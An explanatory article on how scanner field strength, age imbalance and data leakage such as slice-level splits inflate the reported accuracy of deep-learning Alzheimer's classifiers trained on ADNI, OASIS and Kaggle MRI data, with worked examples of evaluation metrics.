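# Dataset bias and confounding in Alzheimer's disease classifiers trained on brain scans

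## How brain scans are classified and how accuracy is measured

Alzheimer's disease (AD) kills nerve cells and shrinks the brain, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show this shrinkage. Researchers have trained deep-learning programs to sort brain scans by diagnosis, and many report more than 90% accuracy in telling patients from healthy people. But patients and healthy people in a research collection also differ in other ways, such as their age or the machine that scanned them. A program that relies on one of these differences can score well without detecting the disease or being of any use in a clinic.

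*Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) describes a sample of 514 people with mild cognitive problems from ADNI, a large American cohort. Within five years, 254 of them received a diagnosis of AD and 260 did not. Scanners with a 1.5-tesla (1.5 T) magnet produced 184 of the 254 scans from people who were later diagnosed, but only 122 of the 260 from those who were not. The remaining scans came from stronger 3 T machines. A rule that predicts AD for every 1.5 T scan and no AD for every 3 T scan uses no information about the brain, yet it is right for 322 of the 514 people, or 63%, compared with about half for a coin toss.

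A neural network could learn to classify scans by the scanner that made them, without being designed to, because the scanner affects the image. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank raw brain scans from an autism dataset to 12 × 12 × 12 blocks, far too coarse to show fine anatomy. A simple classifier could still identify which of six sites had made each scan, with a score of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

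### The disease, its stages and the cohorts

AD usually starts slowly and worsens over years. Before dementia, patients pass through mild cognitive impairment (MCI), with measurable deficits not severe enough to count as dementia. Some people with MCI go on to Alzheimer's dementia, some to another kind of dementia, and some stay as they are. The comparison group is people without cognitive impairment, labeled cognitively normal (CN).

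Most classifiers use T1-weighted MRI, the standard anatomical scan. *PredatorNet*, a 2026 paper on one such classifier, lists the visible signs of AD on these scans as a thinner cortex, a smaller hippocampus (a structure important for memory) and larger ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain). None of these signs is unique to AD, since brains also lose tissue with ordinary ageing. Petersen and colleagues gave a simple statistical model each person's age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. This model did better on average than their neural network.

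The label AD in these datasets is usually a clinician's diagnosis. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (Chen, Liu and Cheng, 2026) points out that a clinical label describes a syndrome and may cover quite different patients, while a biomarker-based label indicates pathology but doesn't establish that the person has dementia.

Three cohorts supply most of the scans:

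- **ADNI**, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, began in October 2004 with money from American public institutes, drug companies and foundations, according to *Leveraging both Lesion Features and Procedural Bias in Neuroimaging* (2020). Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and correct bias in multi-site neuroimaging datasets*, count 62 sites among its scans.
- **AIBL**, the Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study, resembles ADNI in its admission criteria and scan settings. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks for classification of Alzheimer's disease*, used 598 of its participants, against 1,455 from ADNI.
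- **OASIS**, the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies from Washington University, also includes young adults, so Wen and colleagues kept only 193 participants aged 62 or over. Its AD label rests on a single dementia rating scale and takes in people whom ADNI would class as MCI.

### Three classification tasks

The most common task is telling AD from CN, reported in 25 of the 32 studies that Wen and colleagues reviewed. The reviewers consider its clinical relevance limited because a person with dementia already has symptoms that a doctor can examine. Nine studies tried to separate MCI from CN, which would help find the disease earlier. Seven tried to separate progressive MCI (pMCI), which turns into Alzheimer's dementia within a stated period, from stable MCI (sMCI), which does not.

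Reliably distinguishing pMCI from sMCI would be the most useful of these tasks, because it would tell doctors something they cannot yet see in the patient. It is also the hardest, because both groups have MCI on the day of the scan and the anatomical difference between them is smaller than between people with dementia and healthy people. The label also depends on how long researchers follow participants. Wen and colleagues followed people for 36 months and Petersen and colleagues for five years, so someone who develops dementia in the fourth year would be labelled sMCI in the first study and pMCI in the second. In 2020, Wen and colleagues reported that their networks reached a balanced accuracy (defined below) of 76–89% for AD against CN but only 69–74% for pMCI against sMCI on ADNI participants held back for testing. Chen and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, found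 no consistent advantage for newer designs such as transformers and foundation models.

### From scan to label

The scanner produces a three-dimensional grid of brightness values, one for each small cube of tissue, or voxel. These values have no fixed unit and vary with the magnet, manufacturer and settings, so software prepares the scan before a classifier receives it. In the "minimal" version that Wen and colleagues used, one program evens out slow drifts in brightness across the image, another shifts, turns and stretches the brain to fit a standard template, and a third crops the background. That leaves 169 × 208 × 179 voxels of one cubic millimetre, or about 6.3 million values. A last step rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Without it, their whole-brain network did no better than chance. A more extensive version also warps the brain locally to match the template and removes the skull.

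The prepared scan then goes into a convolutional neural network (CNN). A convolutional layer slides small filters across the volume. Each filter multiplies the voxels under it by a set of weights and adds up the products, so its output is high wherever the image matches a certain pattern, such as an edge or texture. A pooling step then shrinks the volume by keeping only the highest output in each neighbourhood, and the next convolutional layer filters the smaller volume. The whole-brain CNN of Wen and colleagues has five of these blocks of convolution and pooling, followed by three layers that combine the results into a score for each class. Other designs use only a cube around each hippocampus, or divide the brain into patches or two-dimensional slices and combine the separate predictions in a weighted vote.

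Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that its scores move closer to the labels on the training scans. The network can use any pattern that helps, whether it is a shrunken hippocampus or the grain of an older scanner, because nothing in the procedure distinguishes between them. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) write in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* that networks have reached high accuracy for AD, but the image features behind their decisions remain unclear.

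Researchers split the data before training so they can measure how well the network classifies new people. They fit the network's weights on the training set, use a validation set to make choices such as the number of layers or when to stop training, and should leave the test set untouched until every choice is final. Wen and colleagues set aside 100 AD patients and 100 CN participants, matched for age and sex, as a test set and did not use it until peer review of their paper had ended.

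The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each new scan. Wen and colleagues warn that this score is not a calibrated probability, so the share of people scoring 0.9 who have the disease may be far from 90%. People who score above a set threshold are labeled patients, and those below it are labeled controls.

### Sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy and AUC

The scanner rule from the 514 people with MCI can serve as a worked example, with pMCI in place of "patient" and sMCI in place of "control".

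| True group | Rule predicts pMCI (1.5 T) | Rule predicts sMCI (3 T) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMCI | 184 | 70 | 254 |
| sMCI | 122 | 138 | 260 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients the classifier labels correctly, here 184 of 254, or 72.4%. Specificity is the same share for controls, 138 of 260, or 53.1%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 62.8%, and chance is 50%. The CNNs of Wen and colleagues scored 69–74% on this task with a different selection of ADNI participants. That comparison doesn't show that their networks used field strength, but a score in the low seventies looks less impressive next to one of 63% that needs no anatomy.

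Plain accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, is almost the same here (62.6%) because the groups are almost equal in size. It is misleading when the group sizes are less balanced. For example, the ADNI sample in *PANDA* (Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has 297 people with AD and 724 CN participants, so a program that classified everyone as CN would have an accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

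The same classifier's sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold. Suppose four patients have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four controls have scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. Lowering it to 0.2 identifies all four patients but correctly classifies only one control, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity drops to 25%. Raising it to 0.75 gives 50% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Petersen and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity on the validation set. A memory clinic more worried about missed cases than false alarms would choose a lower one.

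The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random patient gets a higher score than a random control. The eight people above form 16 patient–control pairs, and the patient has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUC is 0.81. Bhat and colleagues report an AUC of 0.893 for AD against CN, which means the patient scores higher in about 89% of pairs.

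If a different scanner lowered all eight scores by 0.1, their order would not change and the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, would still be 0.81. But sensitivity at the old threshold of 0.55 would fall from 75% to 50%. A high AUC in a new hospital therefore does not guarantee that the classifier's labels there are correct. None of these measures gives the probability that a person with a positive result has the disease, which also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested.

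### Confounders and shortcuts

A confounder is a variable that affects the scan and is also associated with the diagnosis in the dataset. The scanner can be one, because its magnet affects the image's noise and contrast, and it can be associated with the diagnosis even though neither causes the other. The disease also affects the scan, by changing the anatomy. A classifier that receives only the scan can therefore predict the diagnosis from tissue loss or from noise and contrast that reveal which scanner was used.

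The line without an arrowhead probably comes partly from ADNI's history. *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018) reports that most scans from ADNI's first phase come from 1.5 T machines and those from the next phases from 3 T machines. The phase that began in 2010 also began recruiting people with the very first signs of memory loss. People with MCI who joined earlier were presumably at a later stage, and more of them progressed. Bhat and colleagues also found that 40% of the AD scans but only 21% of the CN scans were made at 1.5 T.

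Definitions of a confounder differ. Wachinger and colleagues define it causally, as a common cause of two things. Age, for example, confounds the association between grey hair and AD because it leads to both. In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) instead require that the variable affect the image and that its association with the diagnosis differ between the sample and the population where the model will be used. Under their definition, age is not a confounder if patients are older than controls by the same margin in the clinic as in the dataset. The causal definition is broader and better for listing what a classifier might exploit, while that of Rao and colleagues is better for judging whether exploiting it will do harm. Even when it does no harm, a scan that only conveys the patient's age is a waste of money,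 since a brain scan costs far more than recording the confounder itself, as Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) observe in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*.

A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a confounder in the dataset. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In one of its examples, a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the image, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. Researchers use the terms loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), for example, lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever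 Hans behavior" and "confounders" as names for the same phenomenon. But a dataset can contain a confounder that a given classifier does not use, so finding an imbalance between the groups does not prove that a shortcut produced the classifier's accuracy.

### Leakage, confounding and population change

Data leakage is the use of information from the test data while the model is being built. Wen and colleagues describe four ways it happens. Scans of one person can end up in both the training and the test set. Researchers can make altered copies of scans, or select features, before they divide the data. They can start from a network that was already trained on some of the test participants, or they can use the test set to tune the model. In all four cases the test is not independent, and its result may not hold even for new people from the same cohort. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage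 and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage more broadly, as any spurious link with the target that arises from how the data are collected, sampled or prepared. Their definition also covers confounding, although the two problems differ in practice.

Keeping the training and test groups separate does not remove confounding. Suppose a team randomly divides the 514 people with MCI into two halves and trains a network that ends up using field strength alone. The test half will show roughly the same imbalance as the training half, so the network will again score about 63%, which is the correct figure for ADNI. In a clinic whose only scanner is a 3 T machine, the same network would classify every patient as stable, with a sensitivity of 0%, a specificity of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Young, Gates and colleagues of 44 deep-learning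 studies of AD, of which 79.5% did not control for confounders and only 15.9% reported a test on an outside cohort.

A change of population between development and use can lower a classifier's accuracy even if it relies on no false clues. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a program that learns to outline brain tumours from 3 T scans of mostly older patients and is then used on scans from ordinary 1.5 T scanners. The image quality differs (acquisition shift), and so do the patients' ages, which affect the size and look of their brains (population shift). The proportion of sick people can also change (prevalence shift). All three shifts could affect an AD classifier even if it relied only on the hippocampus.

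Splitting the data properly prevents leakage but does not fix the other two problems. Any of the three could cause accuracy to drop on a new cohort, so the drop alone does not identify the cause.

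## The same person in the training and test data

Many researchers cut three-dimensional brain scans into two-dimensional slices and classify each slice separately. This lets them reuse networks built for photographs and turns a few hundred scans into tens of thousands of training images. Wen and colleagues took 129 slices from every scan for one of their networks. These slices are far from independent. Neighbouring slices, a millimetre apart, show almost the same anatomy, and all slices of a scan share the same head position, scanner noise and any blur from movement. They also share a label, which is the person's diagnosis.

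A network trained on some slices of a brain can classify the others without having learned anything about the disease, by matching them to the training slices and outputting the same label. With a random split, nearly every test slice will have slices from the same brain in the training set. For example, if a team takes eight slices from each brain and puts a random 80% of all slices in the training set, the chance that a given test slice has none of its brain's other seven slices there is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

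Repeat scans cause the same problem for networks that process the whole brain at once. ADNI participants return for new scans over several years. The 330 CN participants in Wen and colleagues' sample had 1,830 scanning sessions between them, and the 336 people with AD had 1,106. A subject-level split prevents the problem in both cases by assigning people, rather than images, to the training and test sets.

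### Four routes for leakage

Wen and colleagues call it a wrong data split when one person's images appear in both the training and test sets. They cite an experiment by Bäckström and colleagues (2018), who made this error on purpose in a dataset with repeat scans. Splitting by image instead of by person raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, to 99%.

A late split, such as one made after creating rotated or shifted copies of each image (data augmentation), can put copies of one image in both the training and test data. The effect is much the same as that of a wrong split. Selecting features before the split is harder to notice. A scan has millions of voxels, and if a team keeps the thousand that differ most between all patients and all controls, some of those will differ only by chance in a group that includes the future test set. Fitting a scanner correction to all the scans before the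 split can leak information in a similar way.

Biased transfer learning can occur when a team trains a network to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal controls, then adapts it to tell people with mild cognitive impairment from cognitively normal controls. If both tasks use the same controls, the network may have already trained on some of the controls in the second test set, with the same label.

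Without an independent test set, researchers choose settings by looking at the test results. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a network on 50 people, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance would move the scores several points up or down. If the versions made their errors independently, the best one would typically score about 90%, and a paper that reported only that version would overstate its accuracy by about 10 points.

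The four routes are probably not equally harmful. Wen and colleagues expect a wrong split, for example, to do more damage than a late split in which the network only learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. They searched the literature up to January 2019 and found clear leakage in six of 32 studies. Another ten explained their methods too poorly to rule it out. For AD against CN, none of the 13 results from studies without detected leakage is above 91%, while six of the 11 from the other studies are 96% or higher. Only one slice-based study had neither suspected leakage nor a misleading accuracy measure. That study, by Valliani and Soni (2017), reported 81%. It used a single slice from the middle of each brain, so slices from the same scan could not end up in both the training and test data.

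### An experiment with true and random labels

The studies in that survey also differ in their participants and methods, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from leakage. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) changed only how the data were split into training and test sets. Their main dataset contained scans of 100 people with AD and 100 controls from OASIS, the same scans Hon and Khan had used to report 96.25% accuracy. The two groups had similar average ages (76.7 and 75.5 years), and all scans came from the same model of 1.5 T scanner.

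Yagis and colleagues took eight horizontal slices from each brain, choosing those with the most varied brightness values. They trained two versions of the VGG16 network and one ResNet-18 network, all of which had already learned general image features from photographs. They used cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and uses each part once as the test set. The subject-level split kept all eight of a person's slices in the same part, while the slice-level split pooled all participants' slices before dividing them at random.

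They repeated the comparison on 200 people from ADNI and on ten random subsets of 34 people from the OASIS sample. They also ran a test on the 200 OASIS scans with each person randomly labeled AD or control. The table shows the range of per-slice accuracy across the three networks.

| Dataset | Subject-level split | Slice-level split |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS, 200 people | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| ADNI, 200 people | 66–70% | 95–97% |
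| OASIS, subsets of 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| OASIS, 200 people, random labels | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The random labels isolate the effect of leakage, because neither anatomy nor age, sex or scanner can predict them in a new person. But all eight slices of a person carry the same random label, so a network can classify a test slice correctly by memorising that brain's label from the training slices. This is impossible with the subject-level split, and accuracy there was about 50%, as expected. With the slice-level split it was about 95%, almost as high as with the true diagnoses. A slice-level score in the mid-nineties is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything about AD.

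The same networks also failed to detect early Parkinson's disease in another cohort of 200 people. Their accuracy was 47–48% when tested on new people, but 94–96% with the slice-level split.

The gap varies too much between datasets for readers to correct published slice-level results by subtracting 30 points. Slice-level accuracy was close to the maximum in every dataset, so the size of the gap depended mostly on how well the networks did on new people. It was about 30 points with 200 OASIS participants and more than 40 with 34, because having fewer participants made the disease harder to learn without making individual brains harder to memorise. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) found a smaller gap in a collection of brain tumour slices from Kaggle, a website where users share datasets. Although 79% of the test images had a copy in the training set, keeping each patient's images together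 lowered accuracy by only 3.3–7.8 points. Tumours are probably easy enough to see that the networks could do well without memorising patients.

The figures of 66–70% are not an upper limit for MRI either. With the subject-level split, the networks classified 80–100% of their training slices correctly, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that less overfitting might have narrowed the gap. Combining the eight slices into one decision per person might also have helped. Yagis and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Wen and colleagues with 666 ADNI participants, in which balanced accuracy was 79% with a subject-level split and 100% with a slice-level split.

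### Leakage and accuracy across 44 studies

Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, sorted 44 peer-reviewed studies by their risk of leakage. A low-risk rating required explicit confirmation that the researchers had split the data by person. Studies with unclear descriptions counted as moderate risk. High-risk studies had split the data by slice or brain region, had no held-out data, or had several other serious flaws.

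| Risk of leakage | Studies | Accuracy range | Mean accuracy | Studies with external validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% | 5 |
| Moderate | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% | 2 |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% | 0 |

Young and colleagues conclude that the true accuracy of these methods is 66–90% and that leakage is the main reason for higher figures. Their results fit this explanation, but comparing studies by leakage risk is weak evidence that leakage is the cause. The review covers different tasks and kinds of data, including brain waves (EEG), speech and urine tests. The two high-risk studies it names with accuracies above 96% used EEG recordings and urine markers, not MRI. EEG studies also had a higher average accuracy (91.3%) than those using only structural MRI (84.2%), so some of the difference between the risk groups could come from the type of data. The high-risk group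 has only six members, and the risk scale is new and unvalidated, as the reviewers acknowledge. Most of the evidence that leakage is the cause comes from their only comparison within a single study, an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which the accuracy of one of the VGG16 networks fell from 94% to 66%.

Even the range of 66–90% may be too high, because most of the 44 studies had no outside test cohort and no control for confounders. Only two split the data by subject, tested on an outside cohort and controlled for confounders.

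Leakage has probably become less common, though by less than the review's percentages suggest. In the review, the share of studies at high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, while the share that split data by person rose from 33.3% to 71.4%. But the review includes only three studies from the earlier period, so 66.7% means two studies. The survey by Wen and colleagues is a better baseline, with clear leakage in 19% of studies and possible leakage in another 31%. The review is also a poor guide to recent work, since only one of its 44 studies dates from after 2023. Resen, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to June 2025 for *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* and still found that results above 99% often came from single-site datasets without external validation.

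### Slice collections without person identifiers

Slice-level splits persist in papers that use ready-made image collections from Kaggle. One popular collection has 6,400 slices: 3,200 from people without dementia, 2,240 with very mild dementia, 896 with mild dementia and 64 with moderate dementia. It has no person identifiers, so users cannot readily split it by person. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention* (Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu, 2026) lists earlier studies that reported accuracies of about 95% to 99.4% on this collection.

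Deenadayalan and colleagues checked how closely the test slices in their own random split resembled the training slices. They shrank every slice to 32 × 32 pixels and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images have the same pattern of brightness. Of the 960 test slices, 874 (91.0%) had a similarity of at least 0.99 to a training slice. This suggests that the two sets share people, but slices of different brains in the same position may also look very similar at this resolution, and the audit did not measure the similarity between slices known to come from different people.

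The class sizes are a stronger clue. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first OASIS release includes 70 people with very mild dementia, 28 with mild dementia and 2 with moderate dementia. Multiplying these numbers by 32 gives 2,240, 896 and 64, exactly the class sizes on Kaggle. The remaining class has 3,200 slices, which is 32 times 100. The slices are also 176 × 208 pixels, the same size as horizontal slices from the prepared OASIS volumes that Yagis and colleagues used. The collection therefore very probably consists of 32 slices from each of 200 OASIS participants.

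If so, all 64 slices labeled moderate dementia come from two people, and almost any random split puts slices from both people in both the training and test sets. Deenadayalan and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for this class, but their network may only have learned to recognize those two brains. They also tested the network on OASIS as an independent cohort, but some of the training slices probably came from the same participants.

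Some papers that use this collection split the images before making altered copies, and then describe their method as free of leakage. Adeyemi (2026), in *ADD-Net+*, re-examines an earlier network, ADD-Net, which had a reported accuracy of 98.63%. Its developers had doubled the collection to 12,800 images before splitting it, by blending similar images from the same class, so a blend could end up in the test set while its source images were in the training set. Adeyemi blended images only after the split and reached 89.69% with an improved network. He calls this protocol leakage-free, but he still splits by image and acknowledges that slices of one person may appear in both sets. *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer’s Disease Staging Using MRI* (2026) also uses the term "leakage-free" for a protocol that keeps altered copies from crossing the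 split but treats the slices themselves as independent.

Leakage makes a very high score possible but does not guarantee it, because a network must still train successfully before it can memorise anything. When Adeyemi repeated the original order, with blending before the split, accuracy was only 64.01%. He did not know all the original training settings, so his result does not show how ADD-Net reached 98.63%, but the late split was evidently not enough by itself. The network of Deenadayalan and colleagues was similarly unstable, scoring 95.94% in the main run but between 29% and 53% in three further runs on the same split with different random seeds.

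Other Kaggle collections already contain altered copies of their images. *Intelligent Alzheimer's diagnosis and disability assessment* (2025) uses one with 33,984 slices and no person identifiers, splits it at random by image, and acknowledges the possible bias. *GPTNeXt* (2026) trains on the altered images of such a collection and tests on the originals. It reports confirming that no test image has an altered version in the training set, but that check would not detect a different slice of the same brain there.

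Researchers can measure the effect when they can identify which person each scan slice came from. Sifat and colleagues traced the 86,437 slices of another Kaggle collection to 366 OASIS participants. Accuracy was 99.19% when they split the data by slice, and 79.25% when they split it by person and tested on 53 new people. A program that labelled everyone "non-demented" would score about the same as the lower figure, because 285 of the 366 people (78%) had that label.

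Nirjala and Patel (2026), in *HybridDualPathNet*, report that accuracy fell from 98.25% to 73.4% for a network that separates AD, Parkinson's disease and controls, and attribute the drop to the removal of leakage. The first test used only Kaggle slices, split by image. The second added ADNI slices, split by person. Sensitivity for AD fell from 97.4% to 92.5%, while the share of controls classified correctly fell from 98.7% to 57.9%. But the data changed along with the split, and the Kaggle slices were still split by image. Accuracy on the ADNI slices alone was 59.2%, but the test set included only about 15% of the 47 ADNI participants, or roughly seven people.

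Researchers can sometimes recover missing patient identifiers. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, a 2026 audit of brain tumour collections, matches Kaggle images to the original release, which lists a patient code for every slice. The same approach might work for the 6,400 Alzheimer's slices if they do come from OASIS.

### Confounding after a correct split

*Neuro-Duo-MIL* (2026) avoids these errors. It uses one scan from each of 842 ADNI participants and divides the participants into training, validation and test sets before cutting the scans into slices. It also scales the clinical data using values calculated from the training set alone.

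Yet the groups differ in age. Of the 231 CN participants, 173 were in their seventies, compared with 89 of the 200 people with AD, who were more often younger or older. A rule that labels everyone in their seventies CN and everyone else AD would have a sensitivity of 55.5%, a specificity of 74.9% and a balanced accuracy of 65%. Splitting the data by person does not remove this imbalance, or the one in field strength among the 514 people with MCI. A network could therefore gain accuracy by estimating age from the scans.

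## Scanner, field strength and site as clues to diagnosis

An MRI scanner's magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei in the body, most of them in water and fat. Radio pulses knock the nuclei out of line, and the scanner records the faint signal they give off as they recover. A 3 T magnet lines up more nuclei than a 1.5 T magnet, so the signal is stronger compared with the noise and the image is less grainy. Field strength also affects contrast. White matter looks brighter than grey matter on a T1-weighted scan because its nuclei recover faster, and recovery takes longer in a stronger field. At 3 T, radio waves also spread less evenly through the head, which brightens some regions and darkens others, and the image distorts more near the air-filled sinuses.

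Scanners from different manufacturers have different coils and software, and each study's protocol sets the pulse timing and voxel size. In ADNI these differences tend to occur together. *Emphasis Learning, Features Repetition in Width Instead of Length* reports that most of the cohort's 1.5 T scans came from GE machines and most of its 3 T scans from Siemens machines. Typical voxels measured 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.2 mm at 1.5 T and 1 × 1 × 1.2 mm at 3 T. A network that appears to respond to field strength may therefore be responding to grain, contrast, voxel size or manufacturer, and removing one of these clues can leave the others.

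Large differences between scanners remain in ADNI, even though it designed its protocol to keep them comparable and distributes scans corrected for geometric distortion and uneven brightness. Wachinger and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis of ADNI by Kruggel and colleagues, in which the measured volumes of one person's brain varied roughly ten times as much between scanners as between repeated scans on the same scanner. Huang, Chen and Phillips, in *Radiomic feature robustness affected by magnetic resonance field strength*, compared 1.5 T and 3 T scans from ADNI using 120 numerical features describing a structure's shape, brightness and texture. Only 27 agreed acceptably between the two field strengths.

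### How field strength became linked to diagnosis in ADNI

The imbalance arose when ADNI moved to 3 T scanners after its first phase, although it had already scanned a quarter of its first participants at both field strengths. The sample used by Petersen and colleagues contains 700 scans from the first phase and 700 scans at 1.5 T. This match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so a 1.5 T scan in this sample seems to indicate only that the participant joined in the first phase.

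Field strength therefore stands for everything else that changed between the phases, including the recruitment of people with milder impairment, whom ADNI classes as early MCI. In the sample of Petersen and colleagues, 60% of the people with MCI who had a 1.5 T scan received a diagnosis of AD within five years, compared with 34% of those who had a 3 T scan. The later phases also contributed relatively more controls. People with AD make up 44% of the AD and CN participants at 1.5 T, but only 27% at 3 T. (The paper prints a count of 547 controls at 3 T, but its percentages and totals give 429.)

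The rule that every 1.5 T scan belongs to a patient also separates AD from CN, though less well than it separates pMCI from sMCI. The table gives the rule's results on three ADNI samples.

| Sample and task | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues, pMCI against sMCI | 72.4% | 53.1% | 62.8% |
| Petersen and colleagues, AD against CN | 52.2% | 66.2% | 59.2% |
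| Bhat and colleagues, AD against CN | 40.1% | 78.7% | 59.4% |
| 449 people with a PET scan, AD against CN | 32.6% | 59.0% | 45.8% |

The last row comes from *FDG-PET assessment of the locus coeruleus in Alzheimer's disease*, a study of people who also had a PET scan of the brain's sugar use. The imbalance is reversed in this sample, with 63 of 193 people with AD but 105 of 256 controls scanned at 1.5 T. A network that had learned to associate 1.5 T with AD would classify these people less accurately as a result. The direction and size of the bias depend on which ADNI participants a team selects, so readers can't assume that one correction fits all ADNI studies.

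A common way of checking a classifier would miss this problem. Petersen and colleagues trained their networks on AD and CN participants and also tested them on the 514 people with MCI, none of whom were in the training data. A network that used only field strength would score 59.2% on the AD and CN participants and 62.8% on those with MCI. It would seem to have learned something about AD that also applies to an earlier stage of the disease, but the higher score would only reflect a stronger imbalance in field strength in the MCI group.

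A network would probably combine field strength with anatomy. Suppose a person with MCI has a 50% chance of progression based on brain anatomy alone. If field strength adds independent information, the proportions in Petersen and colleagues' sample move the estimated chance to about 61% for a 1.5 T scan and 34% for a 3 T scan. With a threshold of 50%, the person's label then depends on field strength. Across many such borderline cases, sensitivity rises and specificity falls among people scanned at 1.5 T, while the opposite happens at 3 T. In the pooled data, more labels change from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so the overall score improves.

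In *MRI field strength predicts Alzheimer's disease*, Thibeau-Sutre, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues (2022) showed that ignoring field strength can bias the measured performance of deep-learning networks trained on ADNI scans. Their example was predicting who will progress to Alzheimer's dementia. They also noted that deep-learning researchers are not always aware of such biases in the datasets they use.

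The imbalance can also enter through decisions that seem unrelated to scanners. Bhat and colleagues wanted to train part of their system on two questionnaires, one about everyday functioning and one about psychiatric symptoms. Only 265 of their training participants had answered both, and 208 of these (78%) had been scanned at 1.5 T, compared with 27% of the whole sample. They therefore treat the severity scores from that part of the system as exploratory. PET scans had the opposite bias, because ADNI collected most of them in its later phases.

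A change in field strength can also confound studies that follow people over time. Some ADNI participants had their first scan at 1.5 T and all later ones at 3 T, and a program that compares visits could register the change of magnet as a change in the brain. *Predicting cognitive decline in a low-dimensional representation of brain morphology* discarded these participants' first scans for that reason.

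Using only 3 T scans would remove the difference in field strength but not every trace of the study phase. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* lists different settings for ADNI's Philips scanners in different phases, with 170 slices, each 1.2 mm thick, in the second phase and 211 slices with 1 mm voxels in the third. The fourth phase introduced compressed sensing for T1-weighted scans, according to *Design and validation of the ADNI MR protocol* (2024). This technique computes the image from fewer measurements, so it may also leave traces in the scans. If the mix of diagnoses keeps changing from phase to phase, these differences can become clues to diagnosis.

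Some studies still mix field strengths without adjusting for them. *FastSurfer-Based Brain Morphometry and Machine-Learning Classification Across the Alzheimer’s Disease Spectrum* (2026) used ADNI scans from three manufacturers and both field strengths. It relied on ADNI's standard protocol and corrected images, applied no further harmonisation, and did not include manufacturer or field strength in its statistical models.

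### False positives among controls scanned at 1.5 T

Published papers rarely give a classifier's errors separately for each field strength. Bhat and colleagues did so for an MRI-only network, the baseline for their method, PANDA. They trained the network three times on 844 people, with different random starting values, and tested it each time on 177 others. The table shows the averages of the three runs.

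| | 1.5 T | 3 T | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AD | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| CN participants | 37 | 92 | 129 |
| Controls wrongly labeled AD | 52.2% | 14.1% | 25.1% |
| Specificity | 47.8% | 85.9% | 74.9% |
| AUC | 0.695 | 0.814 | 0.789 |

The overall specificity of 75% is an average weighted by the number of controls in each group, so it matches neither group's specificity. The network correctly labelled about 18 of the 37 controls scanned at 1.5 T (47.8%) and about 79 of the 92 scanned at 3 T (85.9%), or about 97 of all 129. Because most controls had 3 T scans, the average obscures the poor result at 1.5 T. The controls scanned at 1.5 T were 29% of all controls but accounted for about 60% of the false alarms. If a hospital had only 1.5 T scanners and its scans resembled ADNI's, this network would label about half of the healthy people scanned there as having AD.

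Field strength alone also predicts diagnosis fairly well in these 177 people. Half of those with AD had a 1.5 T scan and 71.3% of the controls had a 3 T scan, so labelling every 1.5 T scan as AD and every 3 T scan as a control gives a balanced accuracy of 60.7%. The trained network reached 69.1%.

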